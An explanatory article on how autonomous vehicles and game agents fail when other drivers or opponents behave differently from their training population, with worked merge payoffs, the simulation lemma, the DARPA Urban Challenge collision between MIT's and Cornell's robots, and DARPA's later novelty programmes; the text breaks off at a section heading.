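# When other drivers or opponents behave differently: distribution shift in autonomous systems

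## Why a change in other agents' behaviour can break a trained system

Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Snow or a worn camera can cause it, and so can the behaviour of other people. A driverless car, a military aircraft or a game-playing program learns what to do partly from how the drivers, pilots or players around it behave, so it can fail among people with different habits even when its sensors and software work exactly as before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists distribution shift among five practical research problems about accidents, and singles out bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable".

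In Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming cars that have the right of way, and the oncoming drivers let it happen. This "Pittsburgh left" is illegal but widespread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021). A self-driving car trained only in cities where left-turning drivers wait would, when going straight, rate the car opposite as very likely to stay put, pull away on green and find that car across its path. When turning left, it would make a milder mistake, waiting for a gap while the oncoming driver waits for it to turn. A car trained only in Pittsburgh would have a worse problem in those other cities, because it may turn across the path of drivers who don't intend to stop.

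Companies face this problem in practice. WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was driving autonomously in Pittsburgh with a safety driver behind the wheel, and did not yet have state permission to operate without one. Waymo's head of technical programmes said the company first maps the area, then tests for many hundreds of thousands of miles before any member of the public rides.

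Similar customs exist elsewhere. A news story in The Recorder mentions the "California stop", a slow roll through a stop sign when nobody is crossing, and a spot near Ann Arbor, Michigan, where rush-hour drivers regularly cross a double yellow line to queue for a left turn. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for planning software, lists Pittsburgh's left-turn precedence alongside Boston's double parking and Singapore's left-hand traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the finished dataset holds 1,282 hours of driving from those three cities and Las Vegas. An engineer can look up which side of the road Singapore drives on, but the Pittsburgh left is not in any traffic code, and a given driver may or may not follow it.

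### Agents, policies and the parts of a driving system

An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a driver, a pedestrian, an autonomous vehicle or an enemy pilot. Its policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that it uses to choose an action in a given situation. Human drivers have policies in this sense too. The training population is the set of drivers or opponents whose behaviour the system encountered during training.

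Besides writing a policy by hand, engineers can train one in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record people driving and train a policy to copy the recorded actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, where the policy learns to predict what the driver did next in a given scene. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time.

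Cloned policies and policies trained by reinforcement learning pick up the habits of other drivers in different ways. A cloned policy need not contain an explicit estimate of how often others give way. It copies a demonstrator who had already adjusted to the local drivers, so if the demonstrator pulled into small gaps because people there make room, the policy does the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy adapts to the simulated cars, and training can amplify the effect of errors in how they behave. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe how a strong optimiser finds and exploits small inaccuracies in a simulator, producing policies that score well there and fail outside it. If the simulated drivers brake slightly too readily, training will tend to produce a policy that relies on other drivers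 braking.

A driving system usually has four parts. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a similar chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, with prediction inside the deciding stage. A change in how other people drive can leave perception and control unaffected. The errors then arise in prediction, and in planning wherever an objective or a safety margin depends on a certain level of courtesy from others, so even a thorough perception test will not find them.

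### Other agents as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. With other agents on the road, what follows depends on their actions as well. Write $b$ for what the others do, $q(b \mid s)$ for the probability that they do it in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ for what physics and the road then produce. Summing over everything the others might do gives

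$$P(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b q(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Tyre grip, lane layout and traffic lights belong to $T$. Conduct belongs to $q$. The system experiences only the blend, $P$, so replacing $q$ with another policy can change the dynamics it faces even though nobody has moved a kerbstone. (If the others can see a manoeuvre begin and answer it within the same step, $q$ depends on $a$ too, and the argument is the same.)

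At the Pittsburgh junction, $s$ is a light that has just turned green with a car opposite signalling left, and $b$ is either "go at once" or "wait". If both cars go, they will be on a collision course in Pittsburgh or Phoenix, so $T$ is the same in both cities, but the probability of "go at once" differs.

In the standard theory of stochastic games, the many-agent version of the Markov decision process, each agent's transition function $P$ depends on the other players' policies, so it can vary over time even if the underlying environment never does (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that, as a result, an agent's expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less, may change while both the environment and the agent's own policy stay fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation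 Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) finds the same structure in software that controls traffic lights. There, $P$ depends on drivers' behaviour as well as arrival rates and speeds, and when $P$ varies, the values the software has learned for its actions go out of date.

### Familiar scenes with different continuations

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, $p(x)$, while the probability of each outcome given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list faulty sensors and rain heavier than the designers planned for as causes.

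In a shift in conduct, other agents act differently in the same situation, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. The general literature calls any change in $p(y \mid x)$ concept shift. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) applies the term to forecasting road users, where it means a change in the mapping from observed motion to future motion.

Under covariate shift, the old recordings are still correct but incomplete, and Taschin and colleagues note that more training data can solve the problem where someone can collect it. But if other agents behave differently in the new place, some of the old recordings are wrong there, and adding more like them would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

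The scene can look normal even when other drivers' behaviour has changed. Taschin and colleagues note that the same observation of a junction can precede very different traffic over the following minutes. They attribute concept shift partly to things the system cannot observe, such as a user's tastes in a film recommender. A driver's habits are also hidden. If the car opposite looks ordinary and is at an ordinary distance, a monitor that looks for unusual inputs has nothing to flag until the driver acts.

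How to classify a case depends partly on what the system receives as input. If the input includes the city's name and the training data cover Pittsburgh, the system can learn the Pittsburgh left like any other regularity. Problems arise when the fact that separates the two populations is missing from the input or the training data.

Moving a self-driving car to a new city changes both its environment and the behaviour of the drivers around it. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), from the Oxford research group OATML, takes as its motivating case a system that learned in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles and must then be safe in New York, where both the landscape and the drivers' behaviour differ. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of change by using one dataset for changes of weather, city and time of day, and another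 for changes in motion behaviour, created artificially from existing recordings. Treating a change of city as environmental is convenient but a little misleading, because the first dataset covers six locations, among them Moscow, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, which differ in both streets and driving habits. A drop in accuracy between locations does not show which difference caused it.

An automated vehicle can mispredict other drivers even within its operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, traffic) in which it is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the domain, such as a Chinese traffic sign for a vehicle developed for Europe, from inputs inside it that the model never learned properly, such as a rare European sign. A Pittsburgh left on a dry afternoon at a well-mapped junction would normally be the second kind, because every stated condition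 holds but the model's prediction is still wrong.

### A merge with numbers

Suppose a car needs to join a busy lane. If it pushes in, it gains 1 if the other driver yields and loses 10 if the other driver does not, where the loss represents hard braking or contact. If it waits for the next gap, it loses 0.2. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that pushing in offers a small gain and risks a large loss, while waiting carries only a small penalty.

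If a share $p$ of drivers yield, pushing in has an average reward of $p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$. Pushing in is better than waiting when $11p - 10 > -0.2$, which means $p$ must exceed $9.8/11$, or about 89.1%.

| Drivers who yield | Average result of pushing in | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.89 | push in |
| 95% | 0.45 | push in |
| 92% | 0.12 | push in |
| 89.1% | −0.20 | no difference |
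| 80% | −1.20 | wait |

If other drivers yield 95% of the time in training, a system correctly learns to push in. Where only 80% yield, pushing in loses an average of 1.2 points per attempt, 1 point worse than waiting. The problem is easy to miss because most attempts still succeed. In ten trial merges at the 80% rate, there is about an 11% chance that every driver yields.

A fall from 99% to 92%, by contrast, changes no decisions, although each merge brings less reward. How much a system loses by keeping its old decision depends on whether the change moves a situation across the threshold, and how far past it. A system can also be too cautious. If it trained among drivers who yield 80% of the time, it learns to wait, and among drivers who yield 95% of the time it then forgoes 0.65 per merge and holds up the traffic behind it. Bryan Salesky, who founded the driverless-car company Argo AI,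 told the Los Angeles Times that robot cars without reasonably "naturalistic" driving skills would make people mad.

The overall yield rate can also mislead. Suppose drivers everywhere yield 98% of the time when the gap is wide and 70% when it is narrow. The overall rate is then about 95% where 90% of merges involve wide gaps, and about 80% where only 35% do. An analyst who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that drivers behave differently in the two places. This is pure covariate shift, because only the mix of gaps differs. A policy that pushes into wide gaps and waits at narrow ones is right in both places.

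### How large the loss could be

Reinforcement-learning theory has a general result on what happens to a policy's value when the dynamics change. It is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with constants. For rewards between 0 and 1, the value $V$ of a policy in one world and its value $\hat V$ in another satisfy

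$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in expected reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest difference in transition probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. The second denominator is squared because an error can occur at any step and then affect everything after it.

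In the merging example the probability of yielding falls by 0.15 and the probability of refusing rises by 0.15, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.30. (Adding 10 to every payoff and dividing by 11 brings them into the required range. If the payoff attaches to the state in which the merge ends, $\epsilon_R$ is zero.) With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound comes to

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.30}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 1485$$

The largest value any policy can have is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a guarantee that the loss will not exceed 1,485 is worthless. The choice of $\gamma = 0.99$ is not extreme, since at ten decisions a second it corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten seconds. The bound drops below 100 only if the yielding probability differs by no more than about one percentage point.

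Part of the excess comes from the old proof. As Lobel and Parr explain, it lets the model misplace a further $\epsilon_T$ of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their corrected bound, again with equal rewards, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which comes to about 93.7. That is at least possible, though hardly reassuring. It also compares one policy in two worlds. Someone fielding a car wants to know how much worse the policy optimised for the old drivers is than the best policy for the new ones, and for that Lobel and Parr's bound doubles, to 187, and is again larger than the maximum.

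A better derivation cannot tighten the single-policy bound, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. In driving terms, a vehicle in one world receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other world is the same except that each step carries a 15% chance of a crash, after which the vehicle receives no more reward. In actual traffic, a car merges only now and then, most refusals to let it in end in braking, and the trip goes on. But the lemma applies the largest difference found in any state to every state, so it can give the same bound for a city with one awkward custom as for a city where everything is different.

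The true loss could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly total, and only measurement can narrow that range. Dann and colleagues recommend weighting the model's error at each state and action by how often the policies of interest reach them. For a driving system, this means measuring how people in the new place behave in the situations its own driving leads to, rather than on average across all traffic.

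### Populations that differ, populations that react, and opponents

So far $q$ has differed between places but stayed fixed within each one. This is the easiest case, **a different population** whose members have their own habits and do not change them in response to an autonomous car. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that agents with a stationary policy "can be considered part of the world", so ordinary single-agent learning is enough. A policy retrained on the measured 80% yield rate stays right for as long as the habits last.

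**A population that reacts to the system** is harder, because $q$ now depends on what the system has done before. Suppose 95% of drivers yield to a car they take to be an ordinary one. Once they learn that a certain make of robotaxi pushes into every gap, some stop yielding, and the rate drifts towards 80%. The original measurement was accurate, but deployment made it obsolete. Reactions might also help, if drivers learn to leave such cars more room. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) relates such changes, in which others alter their strategy in response to an agent's earlier decisions, to what it calls active non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) warns that single-agent methods can fail here, since the best policy is a best response to the others' policies, which are changing. Recordings of human traffic cannot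 show how people will react to the system, because the drivers in them were responding to other humans. Finding out requires running the system on the road, or in a simulation with drivers who adapt, and continuing to measure.

An average yield rate doesn't predict the behaviour of **an opponent who wants the system to fail**. Such an opponent, for example an enemy pilot or a rival player in a game, chooses $b$ to exploit the system's weaknesses. In the merging example, the opponent never yields to a car that pushes in, so every attempt carries a penalty of 10. The system should therefore wait, at a penalty of 0.2 whatever the other driver does, even if 99% of past drivers yielded. The opponent can also steer towards states that the training population hardly ever produced. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition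 that an adversary learns to visit repeatedly. That transition might come up once a year among ordinary drivers. A larger sample of them is unlikely to expose it, so the test needs a person or a program that searches for it.

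## Finding the assumptions a vehicle makes about others: DARPA's driverless-vehicle programmes

Before developers can check whether a driving system suits a new population, they need to know which assumptions about other agents are built into it. Design documents state some of these assumptions. Others are implicit in thresholds and timers that an engineer chose for a technical reason, without thinking of them as claims about how people drive. The vehicles that university teams built for races run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, are useful examples because the teams published their vehicles' driving rules in detail. Two of the teams also wrote a joint account of how their vehicles collided.

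### From empty desert to traffic

DARPA held its first two driverless races, the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, in the desert. In 2004 the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile route, and in 2005 five vehicles finished. The course had no moving obstacles, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), so the vehicles needed no assumptions about how others would behave. In the notation used earlier, no one else chose a $b$, so the result of an action depended only on the terrain and the vehicle.

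The Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007 added other drivers. According to DARPA, eleven robots shared a closed course on a former air force base in Victorville, California, with thirty Ford Tauruses driven by professionals. Officials judged the robots on their time and on how well they obeyed California's driving rules, and a chase car with an emergency-stop control followed each robot. The event still lacked pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic, according to Urmson and colleagues.

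The winning car, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, shows how assumptions about such traffic end up in software. At a junction with stop signs, Boss recorded when each vehicle's front bumper came within three metres of its stop line. It gave priority in order of arrival, and to the car on the right in a tie. If nobody moved for ten seconds, it treated the other drivers as having given up their turn and crossed at no more than 5 mph. It had no procedure for aborting a crossing once started, and relied on general collision avoidance if another robot set off too. The ten seconds came from DARPA's guidelines, so two robots waiting for each other could easily reach the limit and set off at the same moment.

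### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover (Talos) and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe (Skynet) collided at low speed while joining the same road. Both still finished. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) reconstructed the collision from both vehicles' logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

Skynet reached the junction first and began a sharp turn with concrete barriers close on its right. Its software represented the lane as a polygon with straight edges between GPS points. On a tight bend, this polygon cut off part of the real road, and the barriers filled much of what remained. The planner only produced paths inside the polygon, so small sensor errors could make the turn look impossible, and Skynet kept stopping. Then the tracking software matched some sensor readings to the wrong object, which created a phantom obstacle in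 the lane. The obstacle vanished after about two seconds, but the planner had already marked the lane as blocked, and Skynet reversed almost to the stop line.

Talos was behind Skynet's chase car. A bug in Talos's map had made the lane three metres too wide on the left, so its planner found room to pass the chase car when it should have queued. Skynet reversed into the spot Talos was heading for, and Talos stopped. When Skynet moved forward again, Talos drove up to the stop line, checked its left for traffic with priority, found none, and pulled out to pass Skynet.

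By this point Talos's software had classified Skynet as a static obstacle, because it counted an object as moving only above 3 m/s (about 7 mph) and Skynet was doing 1.5 m/s when it set off again. The software would have blocked off the road ahead of a moving object, but it made no forward prediction for a static one. Inside junctions, it also left out the stand-off distance it normally kept around obstacles in a lane, because MIT's engineers expected obstacles there to be things like sign posts, traffic islands and trees.

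Skynet, meanwhile, was standing still because its planner again found no way forward. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the sensor readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove on. One layer of its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon, and another because Talos was not yet blocking the planned path. By then the planner no longer confined Skynet's own path to the lane, but it still used the lane boundaries to decide which other vehicles mattered. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before impact. In the last half-second Talos was too close to sense properly, and the software assumed Talos would hold its speed and heading.

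Talos was in fact turning right to line up with its new lane. About 0.55 seconds before impact, its planner found no remaining safe path. The emergency routine braked as hard as it could but kept the steering from the last safe path, the right turn, and Talos turned into Skynet.

So Talos's plan was safe only if Skynet stayed still, and Skynet's was safe only if Talos did not cut in. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have completed the pass if Skynet had remained stationary. If Skynet had been moving faster than 3 m/s, Talos would have given way. Its rules worked for stationary cars and faster-moving ones, but failed for a car that was moving slowly.

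In the qualifying rounds, Talos had encountered rows of parked cars on one course and human drivers circulating at 10 mph (about 4.5 m/s), well above the threshold, on another. Fletcher and colleagues also attribute Talos's sharp turn into its lane to its tuning. Both teams had tuned their vehicles to get into lane quickly for situations like the qualifying course, where they had to merge in front of oncoming traffic. The road where they collided was one-way, so there was no oncoming traffic to avoid.

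### What caused it

Fletcher and colleagues name seven contributing factors. Talos had the map bug, could not track slow objects, did not anticipate that a stationary but active vehicle might move, and enforced lane limits too strictly. Skynet detected the phantom obstacles, used a lane model that narrowed the drivable space, and did not allow for the motion of a vehicle alongside it in a junction. They regard only the map bug as a plain mistake and describe the rest as hard trade-offs.

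The 3 m/s threshold was meant to prevent false detections of moving traffic. As Talos moved, its view of a wall or barrier changed, and the visible part could appear to be moving. With a low threshold, the software would have detected many moving objects that weren't there. MIT had earlier tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position in the lane, but during one test the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, classed it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn. The team then stopped classifying objects as vehicles and sorted them into "static" and "moving". This removed one wrong assumption about other drivers but introduced another, that a vehicle moving slower than 3 m/s was static.

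Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots that day. The creeping-car problem occurred in three of them, with Talos treating a slow vehicle as a fixed object. One of the three was a collision with a car called Caroline, about an hour and a half before the one with Skynet. Caroline was driving slowly towards Talos, which tried to steer around it. In two of the close calls, Talos was giving way to an approaching car, the car stopped at the junction, and Talos set off because the predicted time to contact had become infinite. The other car then set off too. A human driver would usually consider that a car that has just stopped might be about to go again.

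People on the course did reason this way. Earlier in the race, when DARPA paused Skynet in the wrong lane, a chase driver mounted the kerb to get past. There was room to pass without doing so, but the driver was presumably allowing for the chance that Skynet would move. DARPA's traffic drivers, unnerved at being unable to make eye contact with the robots, noticed that they were dealing with a different population and began watching the robots' front wheels for a sign of what they would do next.

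Better perception would have helped only partly. When Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data, it recognised Skynet in some frames but also produced a number of false detections. They add that even perfect detection recovers only a vehicle's current motion, which is not enough to predict that a car that has stopped, reversed and stopped again is about to pull forward.

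Engineers had programmed both vehicles largely by hand, with rules, state machines and tuned limits, so the collision is evidence of wrong assumptions about other agents, not of a failure of learning. A hand-written policy contains an assumption about $q$, the probability of what others will do. Talos's policy assumed that anything slower than 3 m/s would stay put with probability 1. A learned policy can contain the same assumption, but it is harder to find because no line of code holds the number.

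### One set of rules for humans and robots

The University of Texas at Austin's team reached the qualifying event but not the final. In *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* (2008), Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues write that the other agents may be robots or human drivers and that "our algorithms make no distinction." The Austin car's software sorted objects by lane and tracked the nearest obstacle ahead and behind in each relevant lane, whereas Talos's software sorted objects by whether they moved.

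This works because Beeson and colleagues explicitly assume that any vehicle will stay in its lane or move only into one it may legally enter. Without this assumption, they point out, a slight curve in the road would make every oncoming car seem about to collide head-on. They argue that human drivers assume the same thing, and that any machine expected to drive like a human must too.

The car allowed for strange behaviour by being more cautious around all other vehicles. Before crossing a junction, it waited for a ten-second gap in every lane it could enter, even lanes that were not on its route. It did this partly because the software modules that monitored traffic had no information about the route. Beeson and colleagues say the caution may be appropriate anyway, since other vehicles might be autonomous and "thus perhaps unpredictable".

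A single set of rules is easy to write and check. But the car loses time, because a margin wide enough for an erratic robot is wider than it needs around a human driver, and in dense traffic a ten-second gap may never come. A single set of rules can also hide a shift in how other vehicles behave, because the car applies the same rules whether robots make up 5% of traffic or 50%. The Austin car did well at the qualifying event, where it completed seven laps of the merging course in its first run and handled junctions with up to four waiting cars without error. But humans drove all the other moving cars on those courses, so the results don't show how the rules would have worked against robots like Skynet.

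### What later programmes varied

DARPA's later autonomy programmes addressed unfamiliar conditions more directly, but most varied the terrain, the sensors or the task and did not vary how other agents behaved.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed to provide mathematical guarantees for vehicles with learned components. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (DARPA, 2020) describes the tests that closed the programme's first 18-month phase. Researchers working with Boeing put obstacles in front of a small taxiing aircraft and obscured its camera. The safety software steered the aircraft around the obstacles and stopped it when its view was blocked. HRL Laboratories fitted an off-road vehicle with a monitor that measured how far its behaviour departed from a mathematical model. A third project had an undersea vehicle inspect structures on the seabed without a prior map.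 The tests measured whether the software detected problems and responded safely. DARPA's account does not mention any test in which researchers changed the behaviour of other drivers, pilots or vessels.

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, did vary how other agents behaved. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, it said that AI systems cope badly with an adversary's surprise actions, as well as with weather and unfamiliar terrain.

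Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe the eight types of novelty that the programme settled on, with examples from chess. Two of them directly change how an opponent behaves, such as by using a new opening strategy or taking more time over each move. Others change the pieces, the rules or the goal of the game. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, image recognition and a separate military domain. The call for proposals had suggested autonomous driving as a domain, but Holder and colleagues do not list it among the public ones.

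SAIL-ON kept the people who designed the novelties apart from the people who built the agents. Holder and colleagues note that researchers had often done both jobs themselves, in which case the novelties were not really unexpected. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly simulator that the programme used, which separates the two jobs for the same reason. Anyone testing a driving system could do the same by having one team choose how the simulated drivers will behave, without telling the team that built the planner.

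In a typical trial, an agent plays a series of games and the evaluators introduce a change partway through without warning. They record how often the agent notices, how many games it takes to do so, and how often it raises a false alarm beforehand. They also compare its results with those of a baseline agent that has no means of adapting. If $P_\alpha$ is the adaptive agent's performance and $P_\beta$ the baseline's, the two main measures are

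$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}},\qquad \text{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}+P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the change. Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 45% after it. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is then 0.75, so the agent has kept three-quarters of the original standard. Performance task improvement (PTI) is 0.6, where 0.5 would mean that adapting brought no advantage. The evaluators also calculate both measures for just the first tenth of the games after the change. For a car this early figure matters most, since a program can lose ten games of Monopoly while it adapts, but a car may crash the first time its prediction is wrong.

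*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for a Monopoly agent that played 100 games per trial against three copies of a simple program. It won 76% of games with no novelty. Across nine categories of novelty, its win rate ranged from 29% to 94% and its detection score from 32% to 90%. In the two categories with the lowest detection score, 32%, it won 78% and 82% of games, slightly more than it won without novelty. In the category with the lowest win rate, 29%, its detection score was 48%. Four equal players would each win 25% of games. This fits Holder and colleagues' conclusion from the whole programme that how well an agent copes with a change does not depend directly on how accurately it detects the change, and that some agents cope simply because their method never relied on what changed. The Monopoly scores do not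 separate changes in opponents' play from other novelties, so they can't show how well the agent handled those changes.

RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) began in 2021 and returned to driving, this time off-road and without relying on GPS or planned routes. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), published as the programme was ending, retraining the system for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy side in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance. The people in the exercise were acting against one another, but DARPA does not describe varying their behaviour and comparing the results. The one-day figure is for new terrain, and nothing suggests that learning how a new group of people behaves would take the same time.

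### TIAMAT and the adversary nobody can model

DARPA's programme page for TIAMAT, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, says it is "often impossible to model an adversary precisely" as they act in the real world. TIAMAT's researchers train systems on many simple, imprecise simulations, whereas most developers respond to a gap between simulation and reality by making the simulator more realistic. The researchers hope that a system trained on a wide variety of simulations will adapt to reality within a day.

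The simulations must share something for this to work. In *From Abstraction to Reality*, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) call these shared elements semantic anchors, meaning abstractions that hold across different environments. Doors vary in design, for example, but all give access. The paper's other examples include logic, natural language and traffic laws, and DARPA's page mentions rules of engagement.

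*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026), which formally describes transfer from abstract simulators, offers some support for the idea. It cites an experiment in which a simpler model of a robot's motion improved the transfer of visual navigation, especially when training time was short. However, that experiment concerned the robot's own motion. When other agents' behaviour is being modelled, an anchor such as traffic law could miss exactly what differs, as it would with the Pittsburgh left. Rules of engagement have a similar limit, because they bind one's own forces and the enemy may follow different ones.

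Noorani and colleagues describe two competitions. In the Abstract Planning and Semantic Understanding Challenge, teams first work in simulation, where they get an hour to explore unfamiliar indoor and outdoor settings before their system receives a new instruction. Later they use a real four-legged robot at an undisclosed site, with eight hours of practice on the day. The proposed measures include how long a team takes to adapt its system, whether the system finds the right objects, and how accurately it reports their locations. The other competition, the Indy Autonomous Challenge, tests control and planning in high-speed racing cars.

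The organisers sort the changes that systems must adapt to into perception and semantics, dynamics and terrain, and missions and tasks. None of these covers a change in how other agents behave, even though adversaries appear in the programme's own rationale. Some teams come closer to addressing this. The University of Pennsylvania team plans to model actions and goals with game theory, and the SRI International team proposes logical methods for handling unfamiliar behaviours. Neither Noorani and colleagues nor DARPA's page reports competition results, but TIAMAT-funded research has begun to appear, such as *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), which is about remote control of robots.

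No document from these programmes describes a DARPA test in which driver behaviour differs by region. The Urban Challenge put driverless vehicles among human drivers, but those drivers were professionals following one state's rules on one closed course. SAIL-ON deliberately changed opponents' behaviour, but it did so in games.

### Writing an assumption list

To list a vehicle's assumptions about other drivers, an engineer can start with the manoeuvres the vehicle has to perform. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduces the headings of DARPA's 2007 evaluation criteria, which include intersection precedence, minimum following distance, queueing and returning to a lane after a pass. For each manoeuvre, the engineer asks what another driver must do for it to be safe.

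The next step is to go through the software for every timer, threshold and region that it ignores. Talos's 3 m/s limit would come to light only here, since no traffic rule mentions it. The 2007 vehicles give an example for each of the main questions:

| Question | Assumption in the software | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who yields? | If nobody moves for ten seconds, the others have given up their turn (Boss) | Another vehicle has the same timer |
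| Who signals? | A car's direction of travel shows which exit it will take (Talos) | A driver swings wide before turning |
| Who brakes, or speeds up? | A car ten seconds away at its present speed will not arrive much sooner (Austin) | The driver accelerates to close the gap |
| Who follows which rule? | Cars enter only lanes they may legally use (Austin) | Near Ann Arbor, rush-hour drivers cross a double yellow line to queue |
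| Who counts as a driver? | Anything slower than 3 m/s is a fixed object (Talos) | A car creeps forward at a junction |

A learned component has no timer to look up, so engineers can change one habit of the simulated drivers at a time and note where the system's decision changes. In the earlier merging example, the decision changes when the share of drivers who yield falls below 89.1%, so that threshold belongs on the list of assumptions.

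Each entry needs a number wherever possible, because "other drivers will brake" is too vague to check. Suppose a car merges at speed $u$ and holds it, a faster car is approaching from behind at speed $v$, the gap between them is $d$, and the driver behind takes time $\tau$ to react. To avoid contact, that driver must brake at a rate of at least

$$\frac{(v-u)^2}{2\,\bigl(d-(v-u)\tau\bigr)}$$

At $v = 13.4$ m/s (30 mph), $u = 5$ m/s and $d = 20$ m, this comes to 1.8 m/s² if the driver reacts instantly, and 3.0 m/s² if the reaction takes one second. The merge therefore depends on an assumption about attention as well as one about braking, and both belong on the list. (Some formal safety methods fix limits on such quantities in advance.)

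Finally, the engineer records which drivers each number came from and what the vehicle will do if the assumption is false. Entries with a severe outcome and no fallback should come first. Boss's ten-second rule would be near the top, because the car could not abandon a crossing.

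## Measuring how drivers differ between places

Each number on an assumption list, such as how hard other drivers brake or how many of them yield, comes from a particular population of drivers. To check whether it holds in a new city, engineers need to record traffic there and recalculate it. They usually start from trajectories, which list each road user's position several times a second and can come from a drone, a roadside camera or the sensors on a passing car.

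From these an analyst can compute the gap between two cars, measured bumper to bumper, and the headway, which here means the time the following car needs to cover that gap at its current speed. A car travelling at 8 m/s, 12 m behind the next one, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. Some authors measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of a car, so published figures are not always comparable. The accepted gap is the space a driver chooses to move into when changing lanes or pulling out.

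A yielding rate is the number of times drivers gave way divided by the number of times they could have. The second number needs a careful definition, because a car that was too far away to matter neither yielded nor refused. Counting such cars as yielding overstates how often a city's drivers give way.

The merging example from earlier shows roughly how much data this takes. Pushing in was the better choice only if more than 89.1% of drivers yielded. If 80 out of 100 observed drivers yield, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which is enough to conclude that the car should wait. If the observed rate is 92%, the analyst needs about 340 encounters before the whole interval is above 89.1%. The encounters must be separate and at similar gaps, since drivers yield more readily when the gap is wide.

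### Comparing similar roads

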